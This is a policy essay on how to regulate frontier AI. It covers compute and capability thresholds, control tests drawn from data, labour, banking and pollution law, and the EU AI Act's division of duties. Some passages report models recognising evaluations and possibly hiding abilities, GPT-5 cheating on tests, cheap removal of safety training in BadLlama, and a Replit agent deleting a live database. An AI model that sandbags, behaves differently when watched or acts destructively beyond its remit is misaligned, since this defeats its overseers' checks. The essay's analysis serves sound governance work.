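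People looking at similar evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed by July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but saw only the public version of its findings, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had. On 9 November, Anthropic stated in a safety document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second the pace of the whole company, but a regulator who had to apply a duty to "the model" would struggle with them.

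Expectations matter here because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to solve this by requiring tests with a safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning well before developers had scaled it up sixfold. A year later, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

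Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. But passing a knowledge test doesn't show that a model would help an amateur in a laboratory, and studies of real laboratory work are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and one group used AI models while the other used only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the main steps, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times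 as likely. The plausible range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a serious danger. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released stronger models.

### What a low score means

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a practice system has shown it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts.

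*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. On a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level, Google DeepMind researchers had reported a score of 29% earlier that year, and another team had reached 72%. Turtayev's team scored 95% with ordinary prompting, standard tools and several attempts at each puzzle. Newer models account for some of the difference, but a regulator who set a tier at 50% and relied on the first result would have concluded that models were well below it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having underestimated its models was low.

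Models can also tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but it could hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its conclusions about misaligned models, which may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

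For the 2025 release of GPT-5, METR used an AI system to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was holding back. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose but had cheated many times. This check works only while a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

### The incentive not to look

If duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer saves money by not finding it. It can do this without lying, by testing late, stopping after a week, or choosing tasks the model is bad at, all of which look like ordinary decisions about staff time. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because a developer has to know its compute total to plan a training run.

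Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for the February rewrite. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Its behavior in November fits that explanation. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold, with no obvious commercial reason to do so. By then, meeting the threshold required extra security research, closer monitoring of the company's own staff and systems, and published reports, but no automatic pause. One case proves little, and the company had other reasons to be careful in a document for investors. Still, it suggests that companies are more likely to report honestly when the resulting duties are lighter. A tier strict enough to stop a dangerous model may therefore discourage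 a company from declaring that its model has reached it.

Companies can also stop meeting duties they have accepted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported an eleven-month gap in the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Under a tier system, someone needs to check the safeguards as well as the tests.

### Outside testers, presumptions and early signs

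The usual response to these problems is to propose outside testers, who have no reason to avoid a bad result, but at present they depend heavily on the company. For its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, METR (2026) worked mainly from information Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It had ten business days to run a few tests itself. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

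Evaluators with deeper access may be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR saw extensive confidential data for its later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern. A government tester bound by confidentiality could see the evidence and act on it without publishing it. ARI argues that government should provide this checking at first, because no private market for it exists yet. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law requiring outside testing and placing evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has begun to do this voluntarily.

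A legislature can also require the tests themselves, using compute as a first filter to decide who must run them. Developers could then no longer skip testing, but they could still do it badly. The law could therefore presume that a large model has reached the tier unless its developer shows otherwise, much as the EU does with high-impact capabilities. A weak test would then leave the developer with the heavier duties, but so would some harmless models. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Under a strict presumption, Anthropic would have borne the heavier duties until it produced better evidence, even though both organizations considered the risk very low.

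Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They accept that a law could refer directly to dangerous properties once models clearly show them, but they think much of the value of regulating frontier AI lies in learning about dangers before that point. A duty to gather evidence of a danger therefore cannot depend on a model having already shown it. They would attach the duties to large developers instead of to models.

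In its 2026 policy, Anthropic suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger lighter versions of the same duties. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work this way. A quick biology test is a reasonable way to decide which models need a slow and expensive test, but it is a poor reason to block a release now that most leading models pass it. Unlike a compute threshold, the quick test would also identify a small distilled model that had learned the same biology from a larger one.

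## How control tests have worked in other law

Control tests need no benchmarks, so a company cannot escape them by testing its model badly or late. Supporters expect them to last longer than technical measures and to be harder to game. Lawyers have used control tests in other fields for decades, and four of these tests have histories long enough to check both expectations. One comes from European data protection law, and the other three from American labour, banking and pollution law.

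### The data controller

European data protection law puts most of its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. An organisation that only handles data on a controller's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties. The EU adopted this definition of a controller in 1995, nine years before Facebook existed, and kept it almost word for word in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018.

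The leading case concerns a Facebook fan page run by Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a private education provider in Germany. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 5 June 2018, C-210/16, Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein* explains that Facebook used cookies (small files stored on a visitor's device) to collect data on the page's visitors, then gave the academy anonymous statistics about its audience. In November 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the academy to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The academy replied that it had no say in what Facebook collected, and two German courts agreed.

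In June 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the academy, which ran the page, was a controller jointly with Facebook because it had set the filters, such as age, gender and relationship status, that shaped its statistics. Merely using a social network would not have been enough, as EU Law Analysis (2018) notes. IAB Europe, the advertising industry's association, thinks a key factor was that the page could attract people without Facebook accounts, whom Facebook might not otherwise have reached.

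The academy had little control. It never saw any visitor's personal data, could not turn off the cookies or the statistics, and could stop the collection only by closing the page. The court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, but it gave little guidance on how to divide the responsibility. BDK Advokati's *Who controls the data of fan page visitors* criticises the judgment for not making clear whether the two organisations controlled the same processing together or each controlled its own.

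The court was more precise in *Fashion ID*, decided in July 2019. A German online clothes shop had put Facebook's Like button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had an account. The court considered each step of the processing separately. The shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, because it had chosen to embed the button and gained publicity from it. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

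The GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on who does what, but a person whose data they hold can enforce their rights against either one. Facebook responded to the fan-page ruling by publishing standard terms that gave it most of the duties for page statistics. Page owners could only accept the terms or leave, so their new status brought them legal risk but no more power over the cookies. A German appeal court upheld the order against the academy in November 2021, ten years after the authority issued it.

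### The joint employer

In American labour law, the dispute is over whether a firm's unused power over workers counts as control. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector workers the right to form a union and bargain with their employer. If one firm hires the workers and another directs their daily work, both may be employers, and the union can then require both to bargain. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose members the president appoints, decides when both firms count as employers.

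The National Labor Relations Board had defined "joint employer" narrowly for decades, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *NLRB reinstates 2020 joint employer rule* (2026). It widened the definition in August 2015, when it ruled by three votes to two that the waste company Browning-Ferris was a joint employer of workers at its recycling plant in Milpitas, California. A staffing firm called Leadpoint hired and paid the people who sorted the rubbish, but Browning-Ferris controlled the speed of the sorting line, capped the workers' pay through its contract with Leadpoint, and could reject workers it did not want. Under the ruling, indirect control could count toward joint-employer status, and so could a power that a company had reserved in a contract but never used.

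| Date | Change in the test |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | *Browning-Ferris*: indirect or unused control can be enough |
| December 2017 | A new majority on the board returns to direct control |
| February 2018 | The board withdraws the December decision over a member's conflict of interest, so the 2015 test returns |
| February 2020 | A formal rule requires direct control that the company actually uses |
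| October 2023 | A new rule makes indirect or unused control enough again |
| March 2024 | A federal court in Texas strikes down the 2023 rule before it takes effect |
| February 2026 | The board puts the 2020 text back in its regulations |

A company that signed a ten-year staffing contract just after the 2015 decision would have seen the test change three times during the contract, and a fourth change cancelled just before it took effect. The Texas judge thought the 2023 rule would treat virtually anyone who contracts for labour as a joint employer, because almost every such contract indirectly affects someone's pay or hours.

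The NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) contains the text now in force. To be a joint employer, a business must "possess and exercise such substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one of eight things: wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction. Contractual powers it has not used can only support other evidence of direct control. The party alleging joint employment must prove it.

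The rule also lists conduct that does not count as control, which gives companies much more certainty than the word "control" alone would. A business may tell a contractor's workers what to do, where and when, as long as it does not tell them how to do it. It may also complain about a worker's performance or refuse to let the worker onto its premises. The list therefore shows companies how to avoid the duty. For example, if a company bars a contractor's worker from the only site where that worker has a job, the worker may well be out of work, but the company has not "discharged" anyone under the rule.

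The dispute continues. MacDonald and Orozco (2026), in *NLRB Reinstates 2020 Joint Employer Standard*, write from the employers' side that the board wants to end years of uncertainty. But one board member, who joined the 2026 rule only because the court had struck down the 2023 rule, said on the record that the 2020 test is wrong. According to James and Blakely (2026), in *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*, a service workers' union is challenging the 2020 test in a federal appeals court.

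### Control of a bank

A company that controls an American bank is a "bank holding company" and faces federal examinations, capital requirements and limits on its other businesses. Under the original Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, control meant holding 25% of the voting shares or having the power to choose most of the directors. Both conditions are easy to check, but companies can also easily avoid them by staying just below the threshold. In 1970 Congress therefore added a third, which covers any company that exercises "a controlling influence over the management or policies" of a bank.

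The Federal Reserve has interpreted "controlling influence" in the Bank Holding Company Act broadly. Its *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) explains that an investor can have a controlling influence without being able to decide any major question. Officials looked at the size of the stake, the presence of other large shareholders, seats on the board, contracts that restricted the managers, and business dealings between the two companies. An investor with 12% of the votes had trouble predicting whether these factors together would amount to control.

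Formal proceedings over control were rare, according to the law firm Goodwin (2019), because investors treated the few presumptions the Federal Reserve had published as fixed limits and consulted its staff about the rest. In 2020 the Federal Reserve turned much of this practice into a graded set of presumptions, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). The main ones for an investment in a bank are listed below.

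| Investor's share of votes | Business dealings that trigger a presumption, as a share of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses | Positions that trigger a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 10% or more | A quarter of the directors, the chief executive, or two senior managers |
| 10% or more | 5% or more, or any dealings not on market terms | More than a quarter of a committee that can bind the bank |
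| 15% or more | 2% or more | The chair of the board or one senior manager |

Suppose a bank has revenue of $200 million a year and an investor does $12 million of business with it, equal to 6% of that revenue. With 9% of the votes and no other ties, the investor is presumed not to control the bank. If it raises its share of the votes to 10%, the second row applies and it is presumed to control the bank. The investor can contest that presumption. The Federal Reserve can also find control on other facts when no presumption of control applies, though it does not generally expect to.

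Some commenters thought the percentages were too low and would discourage banks from investing in start-ups. They argued that Congress had meant only "actual control". Others defended the old case-by-case approach because fixed percentages could let companies gain influence over banks while staying outside the regulations. The Federal Reserve made only limited changes. It also declined to extend the new definition to related rules, such as those on lending to a bank's insiders, because those rules address different concerns. The same investor can therefore count as controlling a bank under some rules but not others.

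Companies can also hide control, as in the Fifth Circuit case *Interamericas Investments, Ltd. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1997). In 1985 a group of mostly Mexican investors wanted to buy a bank in Conroe, Texas. Their lawyer, Robert Rice, had warned them that regulators would not approve foreign control, so they set up a company in the Cayman Islands and recruited Texas residents to hold the bank's shares on its behalf. The residents paid with loans from a Houston bank, fully secured by the investors' deposits, and Rice voted their shares under a ten-year trust. Regulators took the buyers to be a group of Texans and let the purchase go ahead.

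The Federal Reserve discovered who had secured the loans only after Rice agreed to sell his shares in 1988, and it brought charges in 1994. The Cayman company argued that its last agreement with Rice had put his shares in escrow, so neither side could vote them. The court answered that the two sides could still have voted them by acting together. The company made $6.6 million when it sold the bank and paid a $1 million penalty.

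The court decided the case on the 25% test, which was drafted to cover shares held through other people and so applied even to this elaborately disguised holding. It said it did not need to consider controlling influence, but remarked that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" could trigger the Act. The Federal Reserve later quoted those words to support its broad reading of controlling influence, although the court had not decided that question.

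### The operator of a polluting plant

CERCLA, the American hazardous waste cleanup law, makes the "owner or operator" of a polluting facility pay. Congress defined that phrase in 1980 as any person "owning or operating" a facility, which left the courts to work out what operating means.

Starting in 1957, a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, polluted the soil and groundwater around it. In 1965 the food company CPC International, later called Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy the plant, and several people held posts in both companies. After a later owner went bankrupt in 1977, state officials found thousands of leaking drums, some exploding. The federal government sued in 1989 to recover cleanup costs it expected to run well into the tens of millions of dollars.

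In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the trial judge held a parent company liable for pollution at its subsidiary's plant because the parent had chosen the subsidiary's directors and taken part in running its business. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, since parent companies always have some control over their subsidiaries and ordinary company law does not make them liable for what the subsidiaries do. The Court said the judge should have looked at the parent's dealings with the plant itself. To be liable as an operator, a company must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. Anyone who does this counts as an operator, even a saboteur who sneaks in at night to release poison.

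This test is narrower than the one it replaced but easier to justify, because it applies to whoever directly managed the source of the harm. It still leaves difficult questions of fact. A director of both the parent and the subsidiary can act for either, and courts generally presume that such a person is acting for the subsidiary when doing its business. The Supreme Court sent the case back because one CPC employee, who held no post at the subsidiary, had played a prominent part in managing the plant's toxic risks. In 2001 the trial court decided that this did not amount to operating the plant.

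Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) describes a later case that distinguishes control over a plant's output from control over its waste. During the Second World War, the American government regulated the production of chromium and controlled its distribution. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the government was not an operator of a chromium plant because it had not run the plant's waste disposal.

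A parent company can still be liable if it is too involved in running a subsidiary's plant. In February 2026 a federal court in Michigan applied *Bestfoods* to the Clean Air Act, which expressly covers anyone who "controls, or supervises" a source of pollution. The plant's owner, EES Coke, had no employees or bank account. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, the court held three companies above it in the DTE Energy group liable as operators. One filled all the plant's leadership posts and another directed its environmental compliance. The third controlled its money, so the plant needed that company's approval to install pollution controls. All three provided services to EES Coke under a contract, but the court still held them liable. Lowenstein Sandler advises parent companies to review such contracts and consider changing what they say about control.

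### Old words and late answers

The wording of the bank, pollution and data tests has held up well. Judges still apply phrases written in 1970, 1980 and 1995, and they have applied the data test to a kind of business its drafters had never seen. The 10^26 compute threshold, by contrast, was in trouble after 38 months. A definition based on who directs an activity does not depend on how fast the equipment is.

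The joint-employer test is the exception, and technology had little to do with it. The work at issue, sorting rubbish on conveyor belts, stayed the same while the majority on the labour board changed with the presidency. The operator test has been steadier, partly because it came from a unanimous Supreme Court, so only Congress or the court can replace it. An AI agency led by political appointees would be more like the labour board, especially if companies and their critics both had a lot at stake in the definition.

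Numbers added to a control test can also last if they are proportions. Congress chose 25% of the votes in 1956 and has not needed to raise it, because a percentage scales with the size of the bank. Fixed amounts go out of date much faster. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal to revise the rules on lending to bank insiders would quadruple the dollar thresholds to catch up with economic growth, according to Davis Polk. A proportion can still be a poor measure of control, and the same proposal includes a fix for passive funds, which buy shares across the whole market and can pass an ownership threshold at many banks without trying to run any of them.

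Control tests do worst at providing certainty in advance. The German academy waited seven years for an answer from the EU's top court, and the government's suit over the Muskegon plant took nine years to reach a Supreme Court ruling. Unlike a developer planning a training run, the academy learned only in 2018 that it had been a controller all along. Of the four, the banking presumptions best remedy this problem, because an investor can check most of them against its own records before buying a share. The Federal Reserve could write them because it had fifty years of cases to draw on, which a new AI regulator would lack.

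Control tests are not obviously harder to game than compute thresholds. Nvidia had to redesign a chip to get below an export threshold, while the owners of the Texas bank needed only a lawyer and neighbours willing to help. Control tests do have the advantage that a court can later look past the documents, as courts did in Texas and Michigan. That advantage shrinks as officials list exactly what counts as control, because companies can then write their contracts to fit the list.

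The tests also vary in how well they find someone able to prevent the harm. The operator test does this best because it ties liability to decisions about waste. The current joint-employer test can miss a company that never sets wages but pays its contractor too little to raise them. The data controller test can be too broad, covering a page owner whose only real power is to leave the platform.

Under all four tests, duties begin only when someone controls something that the law has already identified as needing regulation: personal data, an employee's working conditions, a bank, or a facility contaminated with hazardous waste. An investor's controlling influence, for example, matters only because the company it influences is a bank.

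## Finding who controls an AI system

A judge can usually find out which company decided how a chemical plant got rid of its waste. With an AI system, one company may have chosen its task, another may be able to alter the model, and a third may be able to switch it off. A law that puts duties on whoever controls the system therefore has to define control.

Existing definitions of control are too broad to identify who controls an AI system. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take it to mean that people understand how a system reaches its decisions, can intervene, and can trace responsibility for the result to a person. They concede that there is no agreement on its exact meaning, which makes the term hard to use in legislation. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026),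 in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires someone to notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. They add that control has degrees and depends on whose control is at issue. For example, a clinic can fully control its appointments while having no control over the software that books them.

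### Six powers that an inspector can check

In practice, control of an AI system consists of six powers, and ordinary records show who holds most of them. The first is choosing the system's purpose, which is recorded in contracts and product descriptions. The second is writing the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request. The third is changing the model, which requires access to its parameters. The fourth is giving the system accounts, passwords, a spending limit or the ability to run programs, all of which leave a list of permissions. The fifth is monitoring the system through its logs, and it matters how soon someone reads them. The sixth is stopping the system, which an inspector can check by asking a company to do it and timing the result.

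The earlier healthcare app example involves a developer, an app company and a clinic. The app company might send requests through the developer's application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Or it might download an open-weight model and run its own copy.

| Power | Model reached through the developer's API | Open-weight model that the app company runs |
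|---|---|---|
| Choosing the purpose | App company and clinic, within the developer's terms of use | App company and clinic, within any licence terms |
| Setting the instructions | Developer sets general rules, app company adds its own, clinic types requests | App company and clinic |
| Changing the model | Developer | App company, and anyone else with a copy |
| Granting access and tools | App company and clinic, though the developer can withhold its own tools | App company and clinic |
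| Watching its use | Developer sees requests, app company sees the app, clinic sees the patients | App company and clinic |
| Stopping it | Developer for all customers, app company for the app, clinic for itself | Each holder for its own copy |

With the API, the developer shares in every power over the system but knows nothing about the patients. The clinic would probably notice harm first, but it can only stop using the app. With the open-weight model, the app company can do almost everything the developer could, usually with far fewer staff who understand the model. Several parties have some control in both cases, so a legislator has to match each duty to the power it requires. For example, the duty to correct a fault in the model belongs with whoever can change the model, and the duty to report an injury belongs with whoever would see it.

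### How the EU divides the powers

For high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or control access to education, the EU AI Act assigns design duties to the provider and duties of use to the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. These rules are not yet in force. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices.

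The provider chooses a system's intended purpose. Under draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026, that purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. If these present the system as suitable for almost anything and do not exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk.

Article 26 of the Act gives the deployer most of the responsibility for monitoring an AI system and stopping it. Reed and colleagues list five duties: follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. They regard most of these as duties to take care, which a deployer can meet even if harm follows, but they read the duty to suspend as absolute.

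Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider, and takes over the original provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its safety assessment and that affects whether the system complies with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Companies update AI systems so often that this definition will be hard to apply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the European Commission was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

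### The one-third rule

The Act did not settle when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission answered that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

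The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations determines whether a model's provider has the heavier duties. The one-third rule uses compute to determine who the provider is, so it tests for control by measuring training. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would have covered people who modify large models but not those who make equally deep changes to small ones.

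A company that uses 2 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 does not become the provider, because the threshold is a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10^25. If a company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of its general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the same model would therefore become the provider if the original developer kept its compute secret and the company could not estimate it, but not if the developer had published the figure.

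A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

The weakness of the rule is that dangerous changes can take little compute. For *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, $200 buys about 1.8 × 10^20 operations. The standard formula estimates that the model's original training took about 1.6 × 10^23, so removing the safeguards took roughly a thousandth as much compute. Whoever does this has plainly exercised the power to change the model, yet their compute is hundreds of times below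 the Commission's figure.

The Commission could reply that the one-third threshold is only indicative and that the underlying test is whether the risk has changed significantly. It could therefore treat the person who removed the safeguards as a provider, though that person could not have known this from the threshold. The Commission admits that few modifications now reach a third, expects more to do so as companies spend more on modification, and says its approach may change. It does not explain what happens when two companies modify a model in turn. If each used 30% of the original compute, apparently neither would be the provider of the modified model, even though it had received 60% more training.

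The guidelines do use a control test in one case, when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The customer supplies the examples, and the developer's machines adjust the parameters. Whether the developer or the customer counts as having modified the model depends partly on who controls the parameters. This seems right, because the customer cannot inspect, copy or repair the modified model.

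### The person named as overseer

A deployer can comply with much of Article 26 by naming a competent person to oversee the system. Under Article 14, the provider must have built the system so that this person can understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

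Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act's rule on automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and that it puts the duty in the wrong place. Automation bias comes partly from the system's design, which the provider controls, and partly from the overseer's motivation, workload and organisation, which the deployer controls. An on-screen warning will not do much for an overseer who has to clear 200 cases in a day. They add that the bias is hard to prove in court, since for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been.

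Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The table gives the average share of scans that the radiologists graded correctly.

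| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These readers were qualified and free to ignore the suggestion, as Articles 14 and 26 require. Even the most experienced got fewer than half of the scans right when the machine was wrong. The machine erred on 30% of scans, a higher rate than a hospital would tolerate for long. But *Automation bias*, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt of 74 studies, mostly in health care, found the same tendency. When the review pooled the suitable trials, wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a plausible range of 11% to 44%.

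The evidence on whether people defer more to machines than to other people is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that people defer to advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. That is still a problem for a law that relies on human overseers, because someone who defers to every confident adviser does not control the outcome.

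The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for choosing to use such a system and acting on its output. Responsibility therefore stayed with the authority, which could have changed the system or stopped using it.

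To test whether an overseer has real control, a regulator could copy the radiology experiment by having the deployer insert known errors into the stream of cases and count how many the overseer catches. Few companies would volunteer, because, as Reed and colleagues point out, careful monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it, while a company that monitors little can plead ignorance. As with tests for dangerous abilities, requiring this test by law would be better than leaving it to the company.

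Finding the responsible person is also difficult inside a large developer. The EU's code of practice asks companies with systemic-risk models to allocate four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people in these roles must also get staff, money, information and computing power. This goes further than Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support, but not any particular amount of time.

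### Agents and their users

The user of an AI agent still chooses the purpose but no longer gives detailed instructions, because the agent decides how to achieve it. According to Reed and colleagues, the agent may, for example, recruit other agents, use software tools and make payments.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user.

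| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads, and can pause it |
| 4 | Approver | Gives permission at specified risky points |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an off switch |

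Like the SAE levels of driving automation, these levels describe how the designer has divided the work between person and machine, and indicate little about how well the machine does it. Feng and colleagues insist on separating autonomy from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a simple one that only does arithmetic run all day unattended. Other scales combine the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, describes one by Morris and colleagues in which higher autonomy comes with more general ability. The AI is the "consultant" at level 2 of that scale, but the user is the consultant at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, so a law that used the word would have to specify whose role it meant.

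The levels would be useful in a control test. At level 2 the user can see each step and take over, so it is fair to hold the user responsible for the steps. From level 3 upwards the user may have no way to take over, and responsibility should move towards whoever designed the agent and granted its access. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates so that other developers know how autonomously an agent behaves. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, already bases the strictness of safeguards on the five levels.

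The user in this scheme can be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The approver at level 4 might therefore be a program, and a legislator who wanted a person in that role would have to require one.

Approval also means little if it comes too seldom. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, work out how far apart human checks can be. Suppose each step of a task has at least probability p of being right, provided that all the earlier steps were. The chance that L steps in a row are all right is then at least p^L. If that chance must be at least τ, the largest number of steps between checks is

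L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, someone has to check every 13 steps. Even if the agent gets 99% of its steps right, a reviewer who wants a 90% chance of an error-free stretch has to check every 10. An agent that takes a thousand steps would need a hundred checks, each by somebody alert enough to notice a mistake. Agents that correct their own errors need fewer, but Li and colleagues argue that a check should always come before an action that nobody can reverse. They mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during a period when nobody was supposed to change anything.

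Courts and regulators have so far held the organisation that uses the AI responsible. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline did not allow. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An organisation may also have little defence in claiming that its AI agent was unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that negligence depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable.

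Someone who loses money to an AI agent first has to find out whose agent it was. Blycha and colleagues point out that the technical standards for agents can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not which person is legally responsible for it. The EU has taken a small step toward solving this problem. Mayer Brown reports that guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2026 require an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

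Reed and colleagues think that holding the user responsible is a sound starting point, but that stopping there would be unfair because knowledge is split along the supply chain. They would keep the user mainly responsible and also regulate suppliers according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. They suggest judging whether an agent performed badly by asking if it did at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. Microsoft funded their research, but their conclusion would bring companies like Microsoft under more regulation.

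### Released weights

A developer that releases an open-weight model keeps none of the six powers over other people's copies. Under the EU's guidelines, the provider of a systemic-risk model is still expected to assess and reduce its risks for as long as the model exists, including while people use it. The provider can publish a warning or a safer version, but people who have already downloaded the model don't have to switch to the new one.

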